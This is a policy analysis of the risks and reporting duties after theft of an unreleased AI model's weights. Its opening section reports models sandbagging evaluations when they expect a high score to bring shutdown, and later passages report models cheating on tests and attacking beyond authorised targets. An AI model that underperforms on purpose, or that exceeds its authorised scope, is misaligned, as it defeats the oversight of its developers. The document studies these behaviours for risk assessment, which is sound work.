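A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that this has occurred in experiments. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which leading models underperformed after prompts led them to expect that a high score would lead to their being shut down or having knowledge removed.

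A model can notice that it is being tested and still do its best. A developer that sees this awareness increase during training therefore has a reason to check for sandbagging, but no proof that the model's skill scores are too low. Awareness is a more immediate problem for tests of behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may act more carefully than it would for a thief.

Sandbagging is especially hard to detect in an untested model. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that researchers have to measure it against the model's real capability, which they may not know. If a familiar model's score suddenly halved, testers would investigate, but a new model has no earlier scores for comparison.

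The same paper uses a comparison that a developer could adapt. The researchers gave a model tasks in two forms, one plain and one with a note saying the task was part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. They had instructed the model to underperform secretly on such evaluations so that they could study the behaviour. A developer could leave out that instruction and check whether the stolen model does worse with the note. A clear drop would be a serious warning, but finding no drop would be only mildly reassuring, since the model might recognise the plain task as a test too.

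Some kinds of test may be harder for a model to sandbag. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* reports that models asked to write code sometimes stated in their reasoning that they meant to underperform, then wrote correct code anyway. The paper suggests that having to produce code that runs makes it harder to act on the intention. If this also holds for attack code, a developer can trust a model's hacking scores somewhat more than its multiple-choice biology scores.

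### What the thief lacks

The gains described so far require skill, equipment and time, and the thief may be short of all three. Someone who took only the weights has none of the developer's harness code, internal guides or recommended settings. Developers also train a model on conversations in a particular format, with markers that show who is speaking and when the model is using a tool. A thief who gets the format wrong may see rambling answers and failed tool calls, and conclude that the model is worse than it is.

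Hardware sets another limit. A model with 200 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A widely used AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thief needs at least five chips, plus memory for the text that the model is processing. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts the total to 100 gigabytes, which fits on two chips, but the model may lose some of its ability. A small criminal group could rent this much equipment, but it would need far more to repeat OpenAI's tests of Astra, in which up to 64 copies of the model helped with one attack.

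Good elicitation also takes skilled people. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning harnesses for two models. An intelligence service may have such engineers, but they would need to learn how an unfamiliar model works, and they can't ask the people who built it.

The thief also starts without test results, unless those were stolen too. The developer has the training records and knows how the previous model performed. The thief might spend months using the model for routine programming without discovering that it can break into hardened systems, or might plan an operation around an ability the model lacks. The thief has to run tests to find out what the model can do, and these may take as long as the developer's. A model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test could mislead the thief as well as the developer.

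The thief may also trust a model that behaves badly. A model that cheats as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests could leave a careless thief with attack programs that don't work. One that goes beyond its authorised target, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face incident, could ruin a covert operation by setting off alarms. It would also spread the damage to more victims.

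Most of these obstacles shrink with time. The thief can rent chips, recruit engineers and work out the right format by trial and error. If the thief posts the weights online, thousands of people can share what they learn. A capable thief may therefore get less than the tested level in the first weeks and more a few months later. The chance that a particular thief gets that far belongs in the threat assessment.

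### How to report the result

For each dangerous ability, an assessor should report the tested level, a plausible upper range and a date after which the estimate lapses.

The tested level is the best result that testers have achieved and checked. Readers can interpret it only if they know which checkpoint the testers ran, which harness they used, how many tokens and attempts they allowed, and whether the model had internet access. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of computing budgets instead of one. After a theft, officials could use the lower end of that range to estimate what a thief with little equipment could do with the model, and the upper end to estimate what a state could do.

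The assessor can build the upper range from the gains that testers have measured. In the earlier example, the model solved 46 per cent of the hacking puzzles with 50 million tokens each, and the formula gave a high estimate of 66 per cent with ten times as many. Suppose a better harness raises the score at 50 million tokens from 46 to 55 per cent. If the extra computing and the better harness help with the same puzzles, using both still gives about 66 per cent. If they help with different puzzles, the harness adds its nine points to that, giving 75 per cent. The assessor could therefore report an upper range of 66 to 75 per cent. Astra's results suggest that such gains can overlap heavily. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points with the Standard harness, but less than one point with the adapter.

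This range does not yet account for further training. For a fully post-trained model, the assessor might add a few points for hacking, in line with the results for gpt-oss-120b. For a raw checkpoint, the assessor should say that the top of the range is unknown.

The estimate needs an expiry date because people keep finding better ways to use the same weights. OpenAI published its improved ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-5.6 Sol 20 days after releasing the model, without retraining it. A first estimate might expire after 30 days, and later ones after 90 if repeated testing produces no large jumps. These periods are a matter of judgement. The estimate should expire immediately if someone posts the weights online or the model scores above the top of the range with a new harness.

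After the lapse date, officials should stop relying on the upper range until testers renew it. They can keep using the tested level as a minimum, because the thief's copy keeps any ability the retained copy has shown.

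## Turning uncertain ability into a threat assessment

The range that testers report shows what a model could do for a skilled user. To turn it into a threat assessment, assessors have to judge who has the model, what they want, whether and how soon they can run it, and whether they will sell it or post it online.

In the earlier example, the retained copy solved 46 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles, and the upper range was 66 to 75 per cent. An intelligence service with its own engineers might reach the upper range within months. A small criminal group running a compressed copy on two rented chips might never get past 46 per cent. An assessor who doesn't know which has the model should make a separate estimate for each, because an average would describe neither.

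### Three kinds of thief

The table gives rough starting assumptions, which assessors should revise as they learn more about the theft.

| Thief | Likely aims | Can they run it? | Time to first use | Will they pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State intelligence service | Espionage, military use, faster AI research | Almost certainly | Weeks | Perhaps to domestic companies, rarely to the public |
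| Criminal group | Extortion, fraud, resale | Probably, on rented or hijacked machines | Weeks to months | Yes, if it finds a buyer |
| Insider acting alone | Money, a grievance, or a belief that models should be public | Only with help | Months, or days after a leak | Very likely |

A shortage of computing power is unlikely to stop a state from using a stolen model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China. That is far more than a spy service needs to run one model, though it might not be enough to run thousands of copies for AI research. A state would probably also keep the stolen model secret. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that publishing the weights would harm the state's diplomatic relations, and that developers would tighten their security after a theft, so the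 thief might get only one chance.

Criminals often avoid paying for computing power. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes how the operators of an attack tool sent the decoy their complete instructions, expecting a working model to carry them out. The model was to look for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. These criminals already had a harness and could probably have put stolen weights to use quickly. But they would then have had to pay for the chips, an expense they avoid by hijacking other people's models. A group like this gains from running stolen weights only if the model can do something that hijacked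 and free models can't, and would otherwise do better to sell them.

An insider has the least equipment but may know the most about the model, including how to set it up and what it did in early tests. An insider acting alone can gain money or influence from the theft only by passing the files on, so the assessment depends mostly on who receives them. If the insider was working for a state, assessors should treat the state as the thief.

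Once the weights are online, it matters much less who stole them, because assessors have to assume that all three kinds of thief have the model, along with people who could never have stolen it. Even a small chance of a public leak can therefore account for much of the expected harm.

### How soon harm could follow

Hacking has the shortest lead time because a model can do nearly all the work on a computer. When a software company publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. In a test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, working alone, built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes and 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Each Windows attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Once a thief has a model like this running, the first attacks could follow within days. Defenders are often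 slower. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Most hacking damage slows as victims repair their systems, but some damage can't be undone. The US National Security Agency warned in early December 2026 that discoveries by AI companies threaten encryption, though American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Newsit reports fears that foreign intelligence services are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a stolen model helped a state break older encryption, the state could read messages it had already recorded, even if the senders had since switched to new encryption.

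Biological misuse should take much longer, because people have to do laboratory work. Few of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial completed its core tasks, even with a working laboratory. A group starting from nothing would also have to recruit people, find premises and buy materials without attracting attention. Assessors might reasonably assume many months, though there is little public evidence for a specific figure. They should assume much less time for trained biologists who already have a laboratory and are stuck on one problem that the model can solve.

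A thief can use the model for AI research as soon as it runs, by having it write code, design experiments or produce training data. Outsiders would see no sign of this until the thief's next model appeared, perhaps a year later. By then the thief would have built the gains into its own models, and would keep them even if the stolen model was out of date.

### Added harm and how it shrinks

Added harm is the harm expected from the thief with the stolen model, minus the harm expected from the same thief using only models already available. It shrinks as open-weight models catch up, so assessors need to know how far those models are behind the stolen one.

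Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones on its general index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the hacking skills of two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools, and a theft shortens that time.

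A simple formula shows how the loss shrinks. Suppose the stolen model's advantage over free models falls steadily to nothing over T months, and the thief needs d months to get the model working. The total added harm is then:

H = h(T − d)² / 2T

Here h is the added harm per month that the thief could do on the day of the theft if the model were already running. If T is 4 and d is 2, H is half of h, or half a month's harm at the full rate. Without the delay, H would be two months' harm, so the delay removes three-quarters of it. If T is 7, the same delay leaves about 1.8 months' harm, roughly half of what it would be without the delay.

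For an untested model, T should be longer than the published gaps, which are measured from a closed model's release to that of a comparable open one. A thief who takes a model two months before its planned release gains those two months as well. This raises T from 4 to 6 months and H from 0.5 to 1.3 months' worth. Delays in testing and release would add more time.

The formula assumes that open models catch up smoothly, but they may not. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with realistic protections and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, succeeded in every run it completed, and so did its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, whose typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had automated protection but no human defenders,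 and a configuration mistake made it easier to enter than AISI intended. Even so, someone who had stolen GPT-6 Astra before its release would have had an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked. An average gap of four months doesn't show when an open model will gain that ability. AISI similarly warns that its own estimate does not predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

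The size of the gap also depends on the test. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not even been among the best hackers of its time. Results for later open models vary just as much:

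- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives that gap for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index in October 2026.
- Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, published a score of 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of two leading American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
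- AISI and its American counterpart CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, could not manage the hardest stages of building an attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it still did better than GLM-5.2.
- The testing company Vals had models break into simulated companies. A DeepSeek model met 73 per cent of the goals and a restricted OpenAI model 81 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, the scores were 21 and 27 out of 31.

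Developers can train for well-known public tests, which may make a model look closer to the leaders than it is. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Assessors should therefore test the best open-weight models on the same tasks as the retained copy. If an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 completes an attack that worries the developer, the theft has added little to that danger. Lee (2026), for example, reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

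Assessors cannot use these hacking results to predict when free models will match a stolen one in biology. The gap could also lengthen. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for safety work, and another company might never release a dangerous model's weights. Theft could shorten the gap if the thief used the stolen model to train an open one and released it early.

### What stolen weights are worth

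Assessors also need to know how much the thief stands to gain, because that affects how hard the thief will work and whether anyone will buy a copy. Banerjee doubts that weights have much commercial value. A thief with fewer chips than the developer could not run the model as cheaply, and so would struggle to compete for customers. Another country might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but he questions whether the copy would be worth the price if free models are only a couple of months behind. He also thinks a thief could learn the model's architecture from the weights, but little about how the developer trained it.

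Others expect much larger gains. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from 2025, argues that stolen internal models could strengthen China's military, help its hackers find unknown flaws and speed up its AI research. Chinese companies could also use distillation, training a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, has warned AI companies that China could wipe out the American lead by stealing an advanced model's weights.

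Banerjee's doubts are strongest for a model that is already on sale, because anyone can buy access to it and a foreign company can distil it without breaking in. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. This supports The Cipher Brief's view that a stronger model's outputs are valuable, but it also shows that developers can obtain many of them without stealing weights.

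An unreleased model is different because nobody outside the developer can query it. Banerjee makes an exception for such models, seeing "decent value" in stealing one that greatly speeds up AI research. This narrows the disagreement over the theft of an untested model, but the two sides still differ over how large the gain would be, which depends on how much of the research the model can speed up.

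Banerjee gives the hypothetical example of a model that makes research five times as fast. A thief who used it for four months would do 20 months' work and gain 16. But suppose the model speeds up only half the work, such as writing code and analysing results, and the other half consists of waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. The overall speed is then:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/5) ≈ 1.67

The thief would do 6.7 months' work in four months, a gain of 2.7 months. A gain of 16 months could put a trailing country in the lead, but 2.7 months would be useful without being decisive. China's smaller share of computing power makes the lower figure more plausible, unless the stolen model is also good at choosing which experiments to run.

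Claims about military gains are harder to check. The Cipher Brief points out that the Chinese military already uses American open-weight models, so it would probably use a stolen one too, but this doesn't show how much it would benefit. The extra value of a better model is clearest for hacking, since one model failed completely against Zero Energy and its successor beat it. Assessors should generally expect an unreleased model to have low resale value but high value to a state, especially if it is unusually good at hacking or research. A buyer might still pay well for a skill that no free model has.

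### One branch with invented numbers

Assessors can combine these judgements in a probability tree, in which each branch is a chain of events leading to harm. Suppose the model can break into well-defended networks. Assessors estimate a 50 per cent chance that the thief can run it within 60 days and, if so, a 30 per cent chance that the thief will use it for a serious attack in that time. Multiplying these gives a 15 per cent chance of such an attack within 60 days, assuming the model has this ability.

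That figure assumes the model has the ability, so assessors must also multiply by the probability that it does, which comes from testing. In the earlier example, a positive test left a probability of 86 per cent, which reduces the result to 13 per cent. A negative test left a probability of 12 per cent, which reduces the result to just under 2 per cent.

Because the three inputs are multiplied together, the one with the widest proportional range has the most influence. Before testing, the probability of the ability might be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. This changes the result by a factor of nine, from 1.5 to 13.5 per cent, so testing is the best way to narrow the estimate. After a positive test, the thief's intentions become the main uncertainty:

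| Input | Plausible range | Resulting chance of a serious attack |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability | 80 to 97% | 12 to 15% |
| The thief can run it within 60 days | 30 to 80% | 8 to 21% |
| The thief then uses it for a serious attack | 10 to 60% | 4 to 26% |

Evidence about the thief would now change the threat assessment much more than further tests on the retained copy, which would barely change it. A government is more likely than the developer to have that evidence.

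The calculation goes wrong if assessors treat connected inputs as independent. Suppose the thief is equally likely to be a hostile state or an amateur. The state has a 90 per cent chance of running the model and a 50 per cent chance of then using it in an attack. For the amateur, both chances are 10 per cent. The averages are 50 and 30 per cent, as before, and multiplying them gives 15 per cent. But the correct figure is:

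0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 23%

The average is misleading because the thief who can run the model is also the one more likely to attack. In other cases, the thief who can run it is less likely to attack. If the state wants the model for research and has only a 10 per cent chance of using it in an attack, while the reckless amateur has a 50 per cent chance, the averages stay the same but the correct figure is 7 per cent. The assessment should therefore replace the 30 per cent with the chance of an attack among thieves who can run the model. This is easiest to get right with a separate branch for each kind of thief.

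Other inputs may also be connected. A state is more likely to steal a model it already believes to be exceptional, for instance because it has read the developer's internal test results. A thief who discovers a powerful skill may also become more eager to use it. If assessors ignore these links, they will usually underestimate the chance of the worst outcomes.

The result also includes risk that would exist without the theft. If the thief would have had a 10 per cent chance of carrying out a similar attack with a free model, a stolen model known to have the ability raises that chance by 5 percentage points, to 15 per cent. Assessors need further branches for biological misuse, research and a leak, each with its own time limit. Sixty days is a sensible limit for hacking, but it would make biological misuse look almost impossible.

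### Signs that someone is using the model

Investigators can update these estimates if they find signs of use. The clearest sign would be a copy of the model or a service that runs it. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then enter the phrase into any service it suspects. Like a watermark, this method works only if the developer prepares it before the theft and has some access to the thief's copy. A thief who trains the model further might also weaken the response.

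A seized or breached server may hold other evidence, such as pieces of the weights, or logs with the special markers that the developer uses to format conversations. In AI research, investigators can watch for a rival whose models suddenly improve or start to answer like the stolen one. But a rival can produce the same resemblance without theft by distilling a released model, which means training on its outputs. Unusual orders of biological materials might reveal a weapons project, but not which model, if any, the project used.

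An attack by itself rarely shows which model was behind it. Victims see network traffic and the programs that the attacker left, and several models could have produced both. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced the July break-in days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI could make the connection because it had records of what its models were doing, but a developer has no such records for a stolen copy.

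Developers of closed models also find misuse by monitoring their own services. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how this helped Anthropic discover that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, after which Anthropic banned the accounts. Developers can't monitor a stolen copy this way. A decoy like Symantec's probably wouldn't help either, because a thief with a working copy doesn't need to look for someone else's model.

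After a suspicious attack, the developer can still give its retained copy, rival models and the best open-weight models the same target and see which of them find the attacker's way in. If only the retained copy does, it is more likely that the attacker used the stolen model. If an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 also does, the attack is weak evidence that anyone used the stolen model. A skilled human could have found the same route too, so even the first result would need support from other evidence.

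One model's activity is also hard to pick out when attacks and newly discovered flaws are increasing anyway. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an "onslaught" of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which some people called "Black October". A thief who started using a stolen model that month would have been very hard to notice.

Finding no signs should therefore change the estimate only slightly. Suppose assessors start with a 15 per cent chance that the thief has used the model in an attack, and investigators would link such an attack to the stolen model only 20 per cent of the time. If investigators find nothing, the chance falls to (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85), or about 12 per cent.

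## Reporting a theft whose severity is unknown

A developer may not learn for months whether anyone has used a stolen model, but some reporting deadlines expire within days. Some rules require the developer to report the theft itself, while others require a report only once the theft has injured someone or managers judge that it matters to investors.

Suppose an American developer that also sells its models in Europe has just finished training a new model. On Monday 1 February 2027, its investigators confirm that an intruder copied the weights. The model has not gone on sale, testers have barely started evaluating it, and nobody knows of any harm. The example is set in 2027 because two of the state laws take effect on 1 January of that year.

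### Where the theft itself is enough

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet this duty and others on safety and security. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* describes the Code as voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it still has to comply with the Act.

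The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the kind of incident. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which under the Code includes the exfiltration of model weights. The developer in the example would therefore have to report by 6 February, even though the theft has harmed nobody.

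The five days for reporting a theft may start before investigators are certain it happened. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that reasonable suspicion is enough when a model may have disrupted critical infrastructure, and the Code takes the same approach to breaches. If the developer found strong signs of copying on 25 January and spent a week confirming them, its report might be late.

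A developer that has signed the Code has only a weak argument that the AI Act doesn't cover a stolen model because it isn't on the market. The Code's reporting commitment covers a model's whole life, and its security measures expressly cover unreleased weights. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* notes that companies must run background checks on staff and contractors who might be able to read or change them. It would be odd to require this protection but not a report when it fails. But Latham & Watkins complain that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, and a company that wanted to wait could question whether the theft of a model with unknown abilities is "serious". Reporting is safer, since the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

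The United States has no equivalent in force, but a bill in Congress would create one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Congressman Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would make any unauthorised access to a leading model's weights, or any exfiltration of them, a "critical safety incident", whether or not harm followed. The developer would have to report the incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, so a developer that reported 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

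The bill's critics think it would produce too many reports. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. Its writer worries mostly about loss of control, because test environments always leak a little and a developer might owe a federal report each time a model got out of one. The wording on weights is also broad enough, read literally, to cover an engineer who opens a checkpoint without permission. Congress could fix that by limiting the reporting duty to access by outsiders and actual copying, which should be rare enough for officials to look at every report.

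Another federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will require companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The requirement starts only once CISA's final rule is in force. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, then moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026, so a developer has to check whether the requirement applies yet.

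In 2025, The Cipher Brief's article on unreleased models urged the president to make AI and advanced computing a separate critical infrastructure sector. Even without that designation, a large developer would probably count as part of the information technology sector. Under the proposed rule, a substantial loss of confidentiality makes an incident reportable, even if the stolen material is not on sale. CISA could enforce the duty to report by subpoena and then through the courts. Defence contractors have a separate duty to report within 72 hours, but it covers the theft only if the intruder got into systems holding certain defence information.

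### Where someone must first be hurt

The laws on leading AI models in California, New York and Illinois all mention stolen weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report critical safety incidents. The first kind on its list is unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". A theft that has hurt nobody is therefore not on the list, however dangerous the model may be.

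The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same condition. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider definition, which included the theft of weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York could still widen the duty without a new law, because the office that will run the scheme can consider additional reporting requirements.

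A theft could also fall under the laws' second category, harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This would apply if a thief used the model's expert help to make and release a biological weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight, so criminals who directed a stolen model step by step through a $2 billion extortion campaign, without injuring anyone, might never trigger a report.

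In the example, then, the developer doesn't have to report the theft to any of the three states on 1 February. Suppose it learns on 20 April that a hacker used the stolen model to attack a hospital, injuring a patient. It would have to report to New York and Illinois by 23 April, because both allow 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery, so that report would be due by 5 May. All three states require a report within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the 72-hour deadline, New York and Illinois might not learn of the theft until 81 days after the developer confirmed it.

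If a developer must report a theft only when it reasonably believes the stolen model has injured someone, some thefts may never be reported. An attack rarely reveals which model the attacker used, so the developer may have no grounds for that belief. The condition works better for thefts that come to light through the harm they cause than for thefts that the developer discovers first.

An unreleased model can fall under all three laws because each defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not it is for sale. Each also requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. New York's act applies if the company develops or operates the model at least partly in the state. The threshold is 10^26 operations, including later training. Training the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took about 2.4 × 10^25, less than a quarter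 of that, so a thief could take it without triggering any state duty. A checkpoint copied partway through a larger run might also be below the threshold. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's act takes effect the same day. California's fines go up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report, but the sections of the New York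 and Illinois acts that set these fines apply only to large developers.

### Where the loss must be material

Companies listed in the United States must also disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors, under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023. They do this in a public filing, under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The filing is due four business days after the company decides that the incident is material, and the company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. If the developer in the example is listed and decides on Thursday 4 February that the theft is material, the filing is due on Wednesday 10 February.

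The rule covers any information on a company's systems, including an unreleased model. It applies to listed companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but a privately held developer has no duty to file. A listed cloud company whose servers held the weights would have to judge for itself whether it had to file.

Judging whether the theft is material is awkward for an untested model, because materiality differs from danger. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue might lose a model that cost $200 million and reasonably call the sum immaterial, even though the model can hack into hospitals. Another company might lose a harmless model on which its whole business depends. The SEC expects companies to consider reputation and competitive position as well as the immediate cost. It has also explained that if an attack reached a company's "crown jewels", the company may know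 enough to decide whether the incident is material before the investigation is complete. The weights of a planned flagship model seem to fit that description, whatever the dangerous-capability tests show.

A company can postpone the filing only if the US Attorney General decides that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can add up to 30 more, and a further 60 in extraordinary circumstances involving national security. A developer that wants this delay has to tell the government about the theft, so officials get some warning even if the public disclosure is delayed.

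The table applies each rule to the original case, in which nobody knows of any harm.

| Rule | Is a report due? | Deadline once the duty applies | Who receives it | Does it reach an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | 5 days | AI Office | Probably |
| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, with a link to the state |
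| Illinois, SB 315 | No | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Yes |
| SEC, Form 8-K | Only if the loss is material | 4 business days after that decision | The public | Yes |
| CIRCIA | Only once a final rule is in force | 72 hours | CISA | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | It would be | 72 hours | Department of Commerce | Yes |

A privately held American developer that has not signed the EU Code may therefore have no clear duty to tell anyone promptly that someone has stolen its newest model.

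### What an early report can honestly contain

A developer can fill in a report without knowing how dangerous the model is, because the report does not require a capability score. California's form has four parts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident was connected with the company's internal use of the model. New York and Illinois will use the same four parts.

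Officials will need more than that to decide what to do. By the third day, the developer should be able to add the model's version, its training compute, the previous model's results and a timetable for testing. It should separate what it has established from what it is still checking, as in this invented example.

| Subject | What the developer can state on day three | What it cannot yet claim |
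|---|---|---|
| The loss | The intruder read every file of one checkpoint between 20 and 27 January | That the intruder took nothing else |
| General ability | The model is probably somewhat stronger than its predecessor | An exact score |
| Hacking | The predecessor built working attacks on test software; first results for the new model are due tomorrow | That the model is below the threshold |
| Biology | Nobody has tested the model | That there is "no evidence of danger" |
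| The thief | The intruder used an engineer's stolen account | Which country or group was responsible |

The phrase "no evidence of danger" would be true in this example but misleading, because nobody has tested the model. All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that writes "untested" faces little legal risk under these provisions.

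Regulators can also penalize a listed company for vague wording. In 2024, the email security company Mimecast agreed to pay the SEC $990,000 over its disclosures about an earlier hack. The SEC found that Mimecast had played down the attack by not explaining what kind of source code the hackers had taken. A developer that reported the loss of "some research files" when it knew they were the weights of its next model would be making a similar mistake.

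The three states allow but do not require a developer to amend its report when it learns more. Signatories of the EU Code must send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A listed company that lacks some of the required information when it files must say so, then amend the filing within four business days of obtaining the information.

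Microsoft used this process in 2024. In January, it reported that hackers linked to a foreign state had taken emails from senior staff, and that it had not yet determined whether the incident was likely to affect its finances. On 8 March, it amended the filing to add that the hackers were using what they had taken to try to enter its source code repositories and internal systems, and had sometimes succeeded. The first filing was incomplete but still useful, because other companies could learn from it that the group was active. SEC staff later suggested that companies still deciding whether an incident is material should report it under a different part of the form, Item 8.01, so that investors don't assume it has already been found material.

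A developer reporting stolen weights should say in its first report when it will send the next update, even where the law doesn't require one. Officials can then plan around that date and will notice if the update doesn't arrive. Otherwise they may keep using the first estimate of the model's hacking ability long after testing has produced a new one.

### Why companies wait

In 2026, OpenAI took weeks to tell the government about an incident that involved access to a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, rather than a theft of weights. The access took place in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and it told the government on 10 September. Depending on the exact dates, that was 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of the access and roughly 10 to 14 weeks after it took place. OpenAI later admitted that its response was "not good enough".

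Better monitoring might have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed the access. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the time between August and 10 September. That second period lasted at least 10 days, more than three times a 72-hour limit.

Companies that have lost something more valuable have stronger reasons to hesitate, including liability. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, which must cover the security of unreleased weights. Reporting the theft of those weights gives officials a reason to ask whether the company followed its framework. In Illinois, the Attorney General will receive the report and is the only person who can sue for the penalties. The company's lawyers may want to finish their own investigation before the company notifies that office.

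A developer may also delay reporting a theft because of how investors could react. Much of its value may depend on being a few months ahead of its rivals, and a theft puts that lead in doubt. A company that is raising money or preparing to list its shares has a motive to wait until it can say something reassuring. But investors who bought shares without knowing of the theft may sue when they find out.

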